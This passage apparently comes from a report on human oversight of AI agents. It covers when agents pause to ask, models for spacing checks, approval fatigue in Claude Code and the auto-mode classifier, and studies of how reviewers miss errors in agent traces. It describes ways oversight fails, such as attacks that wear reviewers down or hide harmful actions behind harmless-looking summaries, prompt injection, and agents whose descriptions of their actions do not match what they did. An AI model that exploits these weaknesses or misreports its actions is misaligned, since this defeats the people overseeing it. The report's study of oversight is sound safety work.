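The record should also show who reviewed the text and what they checked. Users of the data-management tool wanted to see the last reviewer's name so that they could ask questions. The name alone isn't enough, because "reviewed by the designer" could mean that she compared the date with the client's brief or that she glanced at the layout. Review also matters legally. He and Do point out that the EU's AI Act exempts human-reviewed text from its disclosure rule.

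Finally, reviewers need to agree on what to do with the information. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to assess two students' chatbot logs, first without CoTrace and then with it. The assessors broadly agreed about how the students had used the AI, but one assessor gave one of the students a mark of 0, while the other kept that student's original mark of 100.

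## When should an AI agent stop and ask?

An agent should stop and ask before any step that would be hard to undo. On a long task, stopping partway may also be worthwhile, so that an early mistake doesn't spoil the work that follows. This mainly saves time, though, and it saves less as agents make fewer mistakes.

A pause point lets the designer correct the date before the text goes out, which a record of who changed it does not. But every pause takes some of her attention, and the agent gets nothing done while it waits.

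### Five kinds of pause point

| Pause point | When the agent stops | What the person decides | On the poster job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Before it starts work | Whether to accept, change or reject the plan | The plan ends with "email the client", and the designer removes that step |
| Clarifying question | When an instruction could mean several things | What she meant | "The brief gives two dates. Which one is right?" |
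| Step confirmation | At a particular step | Whether the step may go ahead, or whether its result is right | The agent shows the email and waits for her to click "send" |
| Takeover | At a step the person should do herself | How to do the step, and when to hand control back | She types her password for the printing firm's website |
| Final check | When it has finished the work | Whether to accept, correct or reject the result | She compares the finished poster with the brief |

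The designer can catch different mistakes at each of these pause points. In a plan review, the designer can see that the agent has misunderstood the job, but the step "add the date" looks fine even if the agent later types the wrong date. The designer can catch the wrong date in a final check, but by then the agent may have copied it to every version of the poster.

Some research systems combine several kinds of pause point. Magentic-UI, an interface for general-purpose agents, shows people the agent's plan and lets them reject it, approve particular steps or pause the work. Cocoa, a system for research tasks, borrows the layout of a computational notebook, a document that mixes text with steps a computer can run. The person and the agent write the plan together and share the work of carrying it out. Morae pauses when it detects an ambiguous choice. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and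 colleagues, 2026) points out that most such systems let people take control but don't work out when they should do so during a long task.

### The controls in OpenAI's Operator

Operator was an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes several levels of control, depending on how sensitive the action is:

- *Takeover.* Operator asks the user to enter login details and payment information, and doesn't collect or take screenshots of what they type.
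- *Confirmation.* It should ask for approval before a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- *Watch mode.* On sensitive sites such as email, the user has to supervise the agent actively while it works.
- *Refusal.* It declines some tasks altogether, such as banking transactions or deciding on a job application.

Only takeover and confirmation are pause points in the sense used here. Watch mode requires the user's attention but not a decision, and a refusal leaves the user nothing to approve. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* cites hard-to-reverse mistakes as one reason for these safeguards.

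Operator relied on its model to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI reported that after Operator moved to the o3 model, the agent asked in 94% of test cases, up from 92% with the previous model, and before every financial transaction in the test set. That is a good result for trained behaviour, but the agent still went ahead without asking in about 6% of test cases. For an action such as sending an email, it would be safer for the software around the model to block the action until the user clicks "send", though the software would still have to recognise every way the agent could send one.

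Operator also had a monitor that examined the screen and paused the agent if it detected signs of a prompt injection, which is text on a website or in an email that tricks an agent into doing something the user doesn't want. This is useful because a tricked agent may not stop to ask.

OpenAI later combined Operator with its deep research tool to make ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, the new agent kept and expanded Operator's controls, partly because it could also run commands in a terminal and connect to services such as Google Drive. Developer products offer similar choices. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for approval or hand an action back so the person can change its details, and LangChain's tools let a person approve, edit or reject an action.

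These controls protect particular actions, but they don't show the user when to check that a long task is going well. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agents and found that such checks were very rare. Some agents paused when they couldn't continue, such as when they lacked a password, but not to ask whether their work so far was correct.

### Is one interruption worth it?

In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed using expected utility to decide whether software should act for a person, ask first or do nothing. For each option, the software multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

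Take the email to the client, with some invented costs. Correcting a faulty email after it has gone takes an hour of the designer's time. Answering the agent's question takes her two minutes. If the agent leaves a perfectly good email unsent, the delay costs ten minutes. Let *q* be the probability that the email is faulty:

- Sending without asking costs 60*q* minutes on average.
- Asking costs 2 minutes.
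- Leaving the email unsent costs 10(1 − *q*) minutes on average.

The agent should send the email if *q* is below about 3%, ask if *q* is between 3% and 80%, and leave the email unsent if *q* is above 80%. Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the agent's doubt. If a mistake took only three minutes to correct, asking wouldn't be worthwhile unless the email had more than a 67% chance of being faulty.

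This calculation assumes that the designer notices every fault when the agent asks. If she noticed only half of them, asking would prevent half as much harm for the same two minutes, and *q* would have to reach almost 7% before it was worth interrupting her. Pausing is therefore worth less when people miss faults, even if the possible mistake is serious.

Horvitz's rule also deals with one decision at a time. On a 20-step task, a mistake at the third step can ruin the next 17, so the value of a check depends on how much work comes after it and where the next check will be.

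### How people find an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents. In 45-minute sessions, each person did five tasks: planning a trip, filling an online shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. Participants checked every step of the first task, but only the final result of the other four.

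Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the result was so far from the request that the whole run was a waste of time. Checking everything was also unpopular, and another participant said, "I'd rather do it myself." Six were still unsure when to look, even when they could take control at any time.

The researchers saw the same four stages in most of the sessions:

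1. *Confirmation.* The person compares the result with what they wanted.
2. *Diagnosis.* If something is wrong, they go back through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. *Correction.* They tell the agent how to fix it.
4. *Redo.* They wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. People sometimes skipped parts of the pattern. Two experienced *Overcooked* players went straight to the key moments instead of reviewing every step, and in two of the invoice trials, people preferred to fix the spreadsheet themselves.

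The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of its actions and what it did. In one case, the list of actions included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Someone who checked only the agent's description would have missed this. On the poster job, the pause point before the email should therefore show the message and the exported poster, not just a summary such as "email with correct date ready to send".

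The seven-out-of-eight result involved agents that failed often enough for people to look for an error in nearly nine out of ten trials. People would probably mind a final check less if the agent usually got the task right. Zhou and colleagues also found that people were happy with fewer checks when the agent was more accurate.

### A model for spacing the checks

Zhou and colleagues turned the Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo pattern into a model that places checks to make the expected total time as short as possible. It needs the following values for each step:

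| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the agent carries out the step correctly |
| *confirm* | Time the person needs to judge whether the work up to this step is right |
| *diagnose* | Time to inspect the step when looking for an error |
| *correct* | Time to explain what went wrong and give a new instruction |
| *redo* | Time the agent needs to repeat the step |

Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

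> T(*i*, *j*) = *confirm*(*j*) + P(no error) × V(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose*(*i* + 1 to *m*) + *correct*(*m*) + *redo*(*m* to *j*) + V(*m* − 1)]

V(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, with all later checks in the best places. The formula always includes the time the person spends on the check itself. If there is no error, they continue from step *j*. If there is one, they find it, correct it, wait for the agent to repeat the work and continue from the last correct step, *m* − 1. The repeated steps can go wrong again, so they need checking too.

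One of the paper's simulations of image editing assumes that the agent has a 91% chance of getting each step right, and that it takes 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to diagnose a step and 10 seconds to redo one. In the poster job, the designer has verified the first two steps, and the next check comes after step 5. With these values, there is a 75% chance (0.91³) that steps 3 to 5 are all correct, in which case the check takes her 10 seconds. There is an 8% chance (0.91 × 0.09) that the first error is at step 4. She then spends 10 seconds confirming that something is wrong and 6 seconds inspecting steps 3 and 4. After she explains the correction, she waits 20 seconds for the agent to redo steps 4 and 5.

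The software calculates these times backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and finds the best next check for each starting point. Correction time does not affect the schedule, because the person has to correct every error wherever the checks are. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the software recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

In a simulated 16-step task, the model scheduled more checks in a group of four unreliable steps than in the steps around it. It spaced checks further apart when each one took longer, or when finding an error or redoing the work took less time. When the agent got at most 70% of steps right, the model scheduled checks at nearly every step, but at 99% it scheduled only one, at the end.

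The model makes several strong assumptions:

- *A result is clearly right or wrong.* This suits a concert date better than the style of a headline.
- *The person doesn't know the task well.* They therefore search for errors from the last verified step instead of jumping to the likely place.
- *Errors carry forward.* After one mistake, the model treats everything that follows as wrong until the agent has redone it.
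- *Verified work is correct.* Once someone has approved a step, the model never looks for errors before it.

The last assumption is risky because the formula has no term for a missed error. In five of the 40 trials in the researchers' first study, people failed to identify an error. In two of these, it wasn't clear what should count as an error, because the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, people noticed an unexpected result but couldn't find the original mistake. With a schedule that assumes perfect checking, the designer could approve a bad date and later search for the mistake in the wrong part of the task.

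### Testing the schedule with 48 people

The researchers then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. All 48 participants tried both methods on shopping, image-editing and *Overcooked* tasks of 8 to 16 steps, in varying order. The agent was a simulation that followed a fixed sequence of actions, so nobody got an unusually good or bad run by chance. It made errors copied from real agents, such as adding a tomato instead of an onion.

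Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with the model's checks, 13.54% less than the 264.70 seconds they took with one check at the end. Time fell by 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for *Overcooked* and 7.46% for image editing. Participants spent more time on checks in total, but less time finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each check was quicker because it covered fewer steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

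Intermediate checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early, but by only about 2% when it came in the middle, and they lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. This is a good reason to put more checks near the start of an unfamiliar task, where they can also reveal that the agent has misunderstood the instructions.

The 13.54% figure probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Every pair of tasks in the comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy rates used for the schedules, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without one. On those tasks, extra checks can only add time. Each participant also did one task without an error, but with only one of the two methods.

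The reported times are also hard to reconcile with the session lengths. Six tasks of about four minutes each would take nearly 25 minutes, but Zhou and colleagues say sessions lasted about 15. The agent's work made up 78% of the reported time, and the researchers had fixed its speed in advance, so participants may not have sat through all of it. If so, part of the total was calculated rather than measured, and people might feel differently about the two methods after waiting the full time.

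A larger gap is that no participant tried any other spacing. The experiment shows that the model's schedule was faster than checking only at the end, but checking every fourth step, for example, might have worked just as well. In a computer simulation, the researchers found that the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best policy of randomly placed checks, which used the same number of checks. That suggests the number of checks matters more than their exact positions, at least when every step is about equally reliable. The simulation is weak evidence for the model itself, because it used the same assumptions as the model.

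The experiment also measured time and opinions. The reported results don't include how many errors people missed with each method. Most participants believed the extra checks reduced errors, but that doesn't show that people check well when asked.

### Less time to save as errors become rare

A simplified example, separate from Zhou and colleagues' model, shows how the benefit of checking depends on the agent's error rate. An agent has a task of 20 steps, each taking one minute. The designer checks its work after every *k* steps, and each check takes two minutes. If she finds an error, the agent redoes every step since the last check until they are all right.

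A segment and its check take *k* + 2 minutes. If each step has a probability *p* of going wrong, the whole segment is right with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the agent needs 1/(1 − *p*)^*k* attempts on average. There are 20/*k* segments, which gives an expected time of:

> (20/*k*) × (*k* + 2) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Steps between checks | 5% of steps go wrong | 1% of steps go wrong | 0.1% of steps go wrong |
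|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (end only) | 61 minutes | 27 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 10 | 40 minutes | 27 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 5 | 36 minutes | 29 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 1 | 63 minutes | 61 minutes | 60 minutes |

With a 5% error rate, checking every five steps saves 25 minutes compared with checking only at the end. Checking every step is slightly worse than waiting until the end, because the checks take twice as long as the work. With a 1% error rate, an extra check halfway through saves only about 20 seconds, and with 0.1% it wastes nearly two minutes.

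Checking every five steps saves 25 minutes overall, but the designer spends about 10 minutes checking on average, compared with under 6 minutes if she checks only at the end. If she has other work to do while the agent is busy, she may prefer to check only at the end because it interrupts her less.

Zhou and colleagues' results may become outdated as agents improve. They justify frequent checks partly by citing benchmarks on which agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Newer agents are more accurate, so a schedule designed for the older ones would now interrupt people too often on many tasks.

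The remaining case for pausing depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, about 2% of 20-step tasks still contain an error. By Horvitz's rule, a two-minute check at the end is then worthwhile only if a faulty poster would do more harm than losing about 100 minutes. A mistake that brings the audience on the wrong day would be that harmful, but an uneven margin would be far less so.

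### Irreversibility, scope and uncertainty

If consequences are the main reason to pause, the agent needs a way to recognise steps with serious consequences. Designers can use three kinds of trigger.

A pause is easiest to justify when the next action is *irreversible*. Zhou and colleagues give examples of mistakes that do far more harm than wasting time, such as booking the wrong flight, emailing the wrong person or permanently deleting a file. They suggest that future systems could have mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Sometimes an interface designer can remove the need for a pause by making the action reversible. If the email program held each message for ten minutes before sending it, the poster's designer could cancel a message instead of having to approve each one. This only helps if she is likely to look at the message in that time.

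*Scope* is how much an action can affect, such as the number of files it changes or people it reaches. It is hard to judge from the type of action alone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A typed command may be easier to audit than a series of clicks, but it often gives the agent more power over files and networks. If the agent on the poster job runs one command that replaces "15 May" with "16 May" in every file in the client's folder, it could also change invoices and contracts. The designer could restore the files if she had copies, but finding all the damage would take a while. The agent should therefore stop when an action would reach files or people outside the task she gave it, and list what would change.

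An agent usually asks a clarifying question because it is uncertain. The uncertainty can come from the instructions, such as a brief with two dates, or from the agent's record on similar steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an accuracy estimate from benchmarks and updating it as the agent works. If the starting estimate is equivalent to 9 successes in 10 attempts and the agent gets the next 10 steps right, the estimate rises from 90% to 95% (19 out of 20), and the software can check less often.

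An agent can also be wrong without being uncertain. If it has misread "15" as "16", it may have no doubt about the date. An agent that should pause for another reason, such as before sending an email, should therefore do so even when it is confident. Singapore's governance framework for agents similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and any limits that the user has set.

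### AutoResearchClaw and pauses that adapt

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of placing pause points in a much longer task. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, including reading the literature, designing and running experiments, and writing a paper. They tested each way on ten topics and scored the papers from 1 to 10, counting 5 or higher as an acceptance.

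| Mode | Where the system receives human input | Planned interventions | Valid papers, out of 10 | Average score of valid papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
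| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six stages from the Pre- and Post-Experiment modes | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot produced the best papers with far fewer interventions than Step-by-Step. Early and late interventions seemed to solve different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system had time to run. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its results but couldn't help when the experiment had produced no usable results.

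However, the "human" interventions were scripts that supplied expert guidance or approved a stage, so they never got tired, misread a result or clicked "approve" just to dismiss a message. The study therefore tests where good advice helps the system most, but not how often the system should interrupt a real researcher.

The poor result for Step-by-Step is also puzzling, because it covered the same six stages as CoPilot and should have received the same guidance there. Liu and colleagues argue that the extra approvals added noise, but chance may also have contributed. The system ran each topic only once in each mode, and its results varied a lot. In a separate test without human input, choosing the best of three runs raised the average score to 5.62, compared with 4.03 for the single runs in the table. The paper's intervention counts are also inconsistent. The text gives 19 for CoPilot and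 29 for Step-by-Step, but the table gives 6 and 23.

One of the topics shows why a warning should also pause the run. The system had to compare eight methods of testing a model's accuracy. In Full-Auto mode, all eight gave results of zero. The software flagged this as suspicious, but the run continued and the system wrote a paper that couldn't answer the research question. In CoPilot mode, the system received scripted guidance to make sure the methods gave different results, and the finished paper contained a real comparison.

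AutoResearchClaw also has a feature called SmartPause, which is meant to stop the system at moments like this. It estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and, if the estimate passes a threshold, asks the researcher to decide. The threshold changes with the researcher's past decisions, so SmartPause stops more often at stages where the researcher often overrules the system and lets it continue where the researcher nearly always approves.

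This is a sensible way to reduce unnecessary questions, but Liu and colleagues tested it only as part of CoPilot mode, so its effect can't be separated from that of the six planned interventions. The approvals were also scripted, so they can't show how well it would learn from a real person.

Learning from approvals could make supervision worse. If the poster's designer is busy and approves ten emails without reading them, a system like SmartPause would treat this as evidence that it no longer needs to ask, and would stop asking even though she is no longer checking its work. A safer version would learn only from approvals with some sign that she had inspected the work, such as opening the exported poster. It would also keep the pause before sending an email, however many she had approved.

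## Do people catch errors at the points where they are asked to check?

People often miss errors even when an agent pauses for them to check. In one experiment, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that researchers had slipped into their work. In another, people who had about five minutes to judge an agent's answer spotted only about half of the wrong ones.

Habituation and automation bias make people less likely to catch errors at these points. Habituation means that people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. When the poster agent asks for the fortieth time whether it may save a file, the designer may click "yes" without reading the question. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, which the EU's AI Act warns overseers about. The designer reads "Email ready, date matches the brief", finds it plausible and clicks "send" without opening the brief.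 Fewer prompts might reduce habituation, but they wouldn't make her more sceptical of the ones she reads.

### Habituation to permission prompts

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

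Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

The drop is consistent with habituation, but it may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. If people who click through quickly also see more prompts, they would make up a larger share of the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt, and that would account for some of the drop. Repetition within a session also can't explain why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands near the start. They may have already picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in other software, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Developers whose own files are at risk might catch more.

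Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

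A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that this has happened. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 30 of them should be refused. Someone who refuses exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does someone who refuses 30 at random and catches only about one of the bad requests. Researchers can't tell these two people apart without knowing which requests were bad, so the planted commands are much better evidence than the 97%.

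The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. A plan may be easier to judge than a line of code. But people may also reject a plan without finding an error in it, because they have a better idea or forgot to mention something.

The approval rate also leaves out prompts people have switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

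People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces an Anthropic study, reports that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let more sessions run with every action approved automatically than new users, who do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption is only evidence that the user was paying attention at that moment, not of how many errors they missed at other times.

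### Developers' case against approving every action

In a report on managing the risks of agents, written to accompany the 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people can't approve every action as agents' tasks get longer. They add that the industry's own evidence suggests this kind of oversight is already under strain.

Much of the cited material consists of developers' arguments and warnings rather than measurements. Microsoft argues for sending only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a human reviewer. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and agents, both identify approval fatigue as a central weakness of human review. Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* anticipates attacks designed to exploit this fatigue. An attacker could wear a reviewer down with requests, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking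 summary.

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's submission to a US government consultation, explains why older safeguards suit agents poorly. Desktop security assumes that users act fairly slowly, and browser security assumes that they can assess the risk of what they do. An agent acts at machine speed and takes over many of the steps where a person would have had a chance to think.

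In its submission, Anthropic (2026) argues that requiring approval for every action removes much of the efficiency, and people might as well do the task themselves. It prefers oversight in which people set the direction, review results and intervene when something goes wrong.

The submission also describes a user who tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent takes it to mean both groups. A prompt such as "Delete 412 emails?" wouldn't expose the misunderstanding, however carefully the user read it, but a list of the senders and dates might.

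These companies sell agents, and interruptions make agents less attractive to customers. They argue convincingly that constant approval is tiresome, but that doesn't show that people catch more errors when they review finished work instead.

### A record too long to check

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors by reviewing an agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and actions. They ran three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent interface that lets people edit plans and approve steps. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

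The first study looked at the existing display, which showed the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Participants ran three tasks at the same time: putting a pizza in an online basket, collecting tuna appetisers from a recipe website, and calculating what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

Participants working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed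 only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. Like the busy designers in the second Figma study, some noticed a problem and did nothing about it. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

The participants' idea of a correct result also shifted. One noticed that a recipe was missing from the list but thought five out of six was good enough. A reviewer can reasonably accept an incomplete list of recipes, but an interface can't easily distinguish that choice from a missed error.

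### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | What it showed | Accuracy when the agent's answer was wrong | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 390 seconds |
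| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

This study illustrates automation bias. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the process seemed logical because the agent had visited the right website and staff directory. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still copy the wrong number at the end. On the poster job, the steps "read brief, update date, export poster" would look right to the designer whether the agent typed 15 May or 16 May.

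People were least accurate on wrong answers with the flowchart, which focused most on the process. They did best with the specification, which separated the result from the process, though some found it confusing without the context and went back to the full trace. People liked the specification's list of assumptions because it showed choices the agent had made without asking, such as assuming that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

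The ranking is tentative because each display had its own three tasks, and the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent the longest on the specification, which may partly explain why they did better with it.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

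Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Result | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
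| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they spotted an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when they rightly accepted an answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers participants spotted, but its percentages and averages imply the counts. Participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one, which accounts for all of the small rise in overall accuracy. They didn't spot any more wrong answers with the new display.

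The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was clearest when people accepted an answer. With the original display, they were much less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a low confidence rating was a useful warning to check again. With the new interface, they were slightly more confident about the wrong ones, so a designer who double-checks only when she feels unsure would lose that warning.

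Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks contributed to the higher confidence, but they didn't test a version without ticks. They wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick. If the poster agent misread the brief, a display like this could put a green tick beside "Date matches the brief".

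The results are uncertain because the study was small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved when people found an error includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence when they missed one barely excludes zero. Many participants also did the task themselves using the web, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so people at work may well catch fewer than half of the errors.

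### What happens if the reviewer misses half the errors

In the earlier 20-step example comparing checking schedules, the designer noticed every error. Here she may miss some. Each step still has a 5% chance of going wrong, and she still checks after every five steps. If she rejects a segment, the agent redoes all five steps.

Out of 1,000 segments, about 774 will be right (0.95⁵) and 226 wrong. If she catches half of the wrong ones, she approves the 774 right ones and 113 wrong ones, so 87% of what she approves is right. The agent redoes the rejected segments with the same odds of getting them right, so the share stays at 87%. The finished poster needs four right segments, and the chance of that is 0.87⁴, or about 58%.

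| What the designer does | Chance that the finished work is right | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | 36% | 20 minutes |
| Checks every five steps but approves everything | 36% | 28 minutes |
| Catches half of the wrong segments | 58% | 32 minutes |
| Catches 90% of them | 89% | 35 minutes |
| Catches all of them | 100% | 36 minutes |

Poor checking can look efficient because people spend no time fixing errors they miss. A study that measures only how quickly people finish could therefore favour an interface that makes mistakes easier to miss.

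Adding more checks helps little. If the designer catches half the errors at each check, the chance of a correct poster is 53% with one check at the end, 58% with four checks, and 59% with a check after every step, when the job takes about an hour. Keeping the four checks and making each one more reliable would be much better, especially since more prompts could make her less attentive.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that she never rejects a correct segment, and that the agent redoes every segment she rejects. It also assumes that she is as likely to catch an error in a long segment as in a short one, which favors the single check at the end. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. An agent that misreads the brief will probably misread it again on the second attempt, so unless she corrects the cause, the same wrong date comes back and she may miss it this time.

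### Checks that take more than a click

If people approve too easily, designers can make approval require some thought. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) propose two writing tools that can't finish the work without the writer.

With the first, a chatbot asked to revise a text offers a few possible next words or short phrases, as a phone keyboard does, instead of writing the whole revision. The writer picks one or types something else, then gets new suggestions. In Arnold and Kim's invented example, an editor asks for a more engaging introduction to an article about a book. The tool suggests "revolutionary" and "groundbreaking", and the exaggeration makes her stop and think about what is interesting about the book.

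The second tool highlights places where the writer might change the text. Pointing at a highlighted word shows a hint, but the writer has to make the edit herself.

Arnold and Kim describe the difference from ordinary tools with an "amplification ratio":

> amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output ÷ entropy of the user's input

Entropy measures how much information something contains, in bits. A choice between "approve" and "reject" contains at most one bit, even if it releases a 300-word email, so the ratio of output to human input is very high. If the designer builds a text by choosing among three phrases 15 times, she contributes up to about 24 bits, and the ratio is much lower.

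But a low ratio doesn't prove that people thought carefully. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people can still accept suggestions quickly and uncritically. They also say they have evaluated the designs only informally, with themselves and a few others as users. They found the tools useful for small changes of wording but not for larger revisions, because both tools draw attention to one local choice after another.

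A similar idea for the poster, which nobody has tested, is to replace the "send" button with the question "What date is the concert?" The software would compare the designer's answer with the date on the poster and hold the email if they differed. This would catch the error if she answered from memory or from the brief, but not if she copied the date from the preview. Answering a question before every small action would become tedious, so this makes most sense for a few facts where a mistake would be serious.

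### When there are too many agents to follow

All of this assumes that one person has time to look at one agent's work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a coding agent that ran for 25 hours and teams of agents that worked in parallel. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms.

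No person could follow 30,000 agents turn by turn. If each agent asked one question an hour and each answer took two minutes, answering them would keep 1,000 people busy full-time. If only 1% of the agents asked a question each hour, ten people could keep up, but each would have to answer 30 questions an hour, all day, and that kind of work encourages clicking without reading.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, to make most of these decisions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user for approval.

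The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did, but those commands were clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

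The testers had refused only six of the 116 planted commands that the classifier let through. Adding a person behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few important requests, with the consequences explained and enough time to examine them, but the experiment didn't test that.

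## Can someone who shares the work also oversee it?

A person who works alongside an AI can also oversee it, but she shouldn't be the only check against serious mistakes. Sharing the work helps her notice early that the AI has misunderstood the job. It can also lead her to see the job the way the AI does and miss the mistakes they share. Researchers have argued both points, but none of the studies below compares people who share the work with people who only review it.

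### The case for a separate overseer

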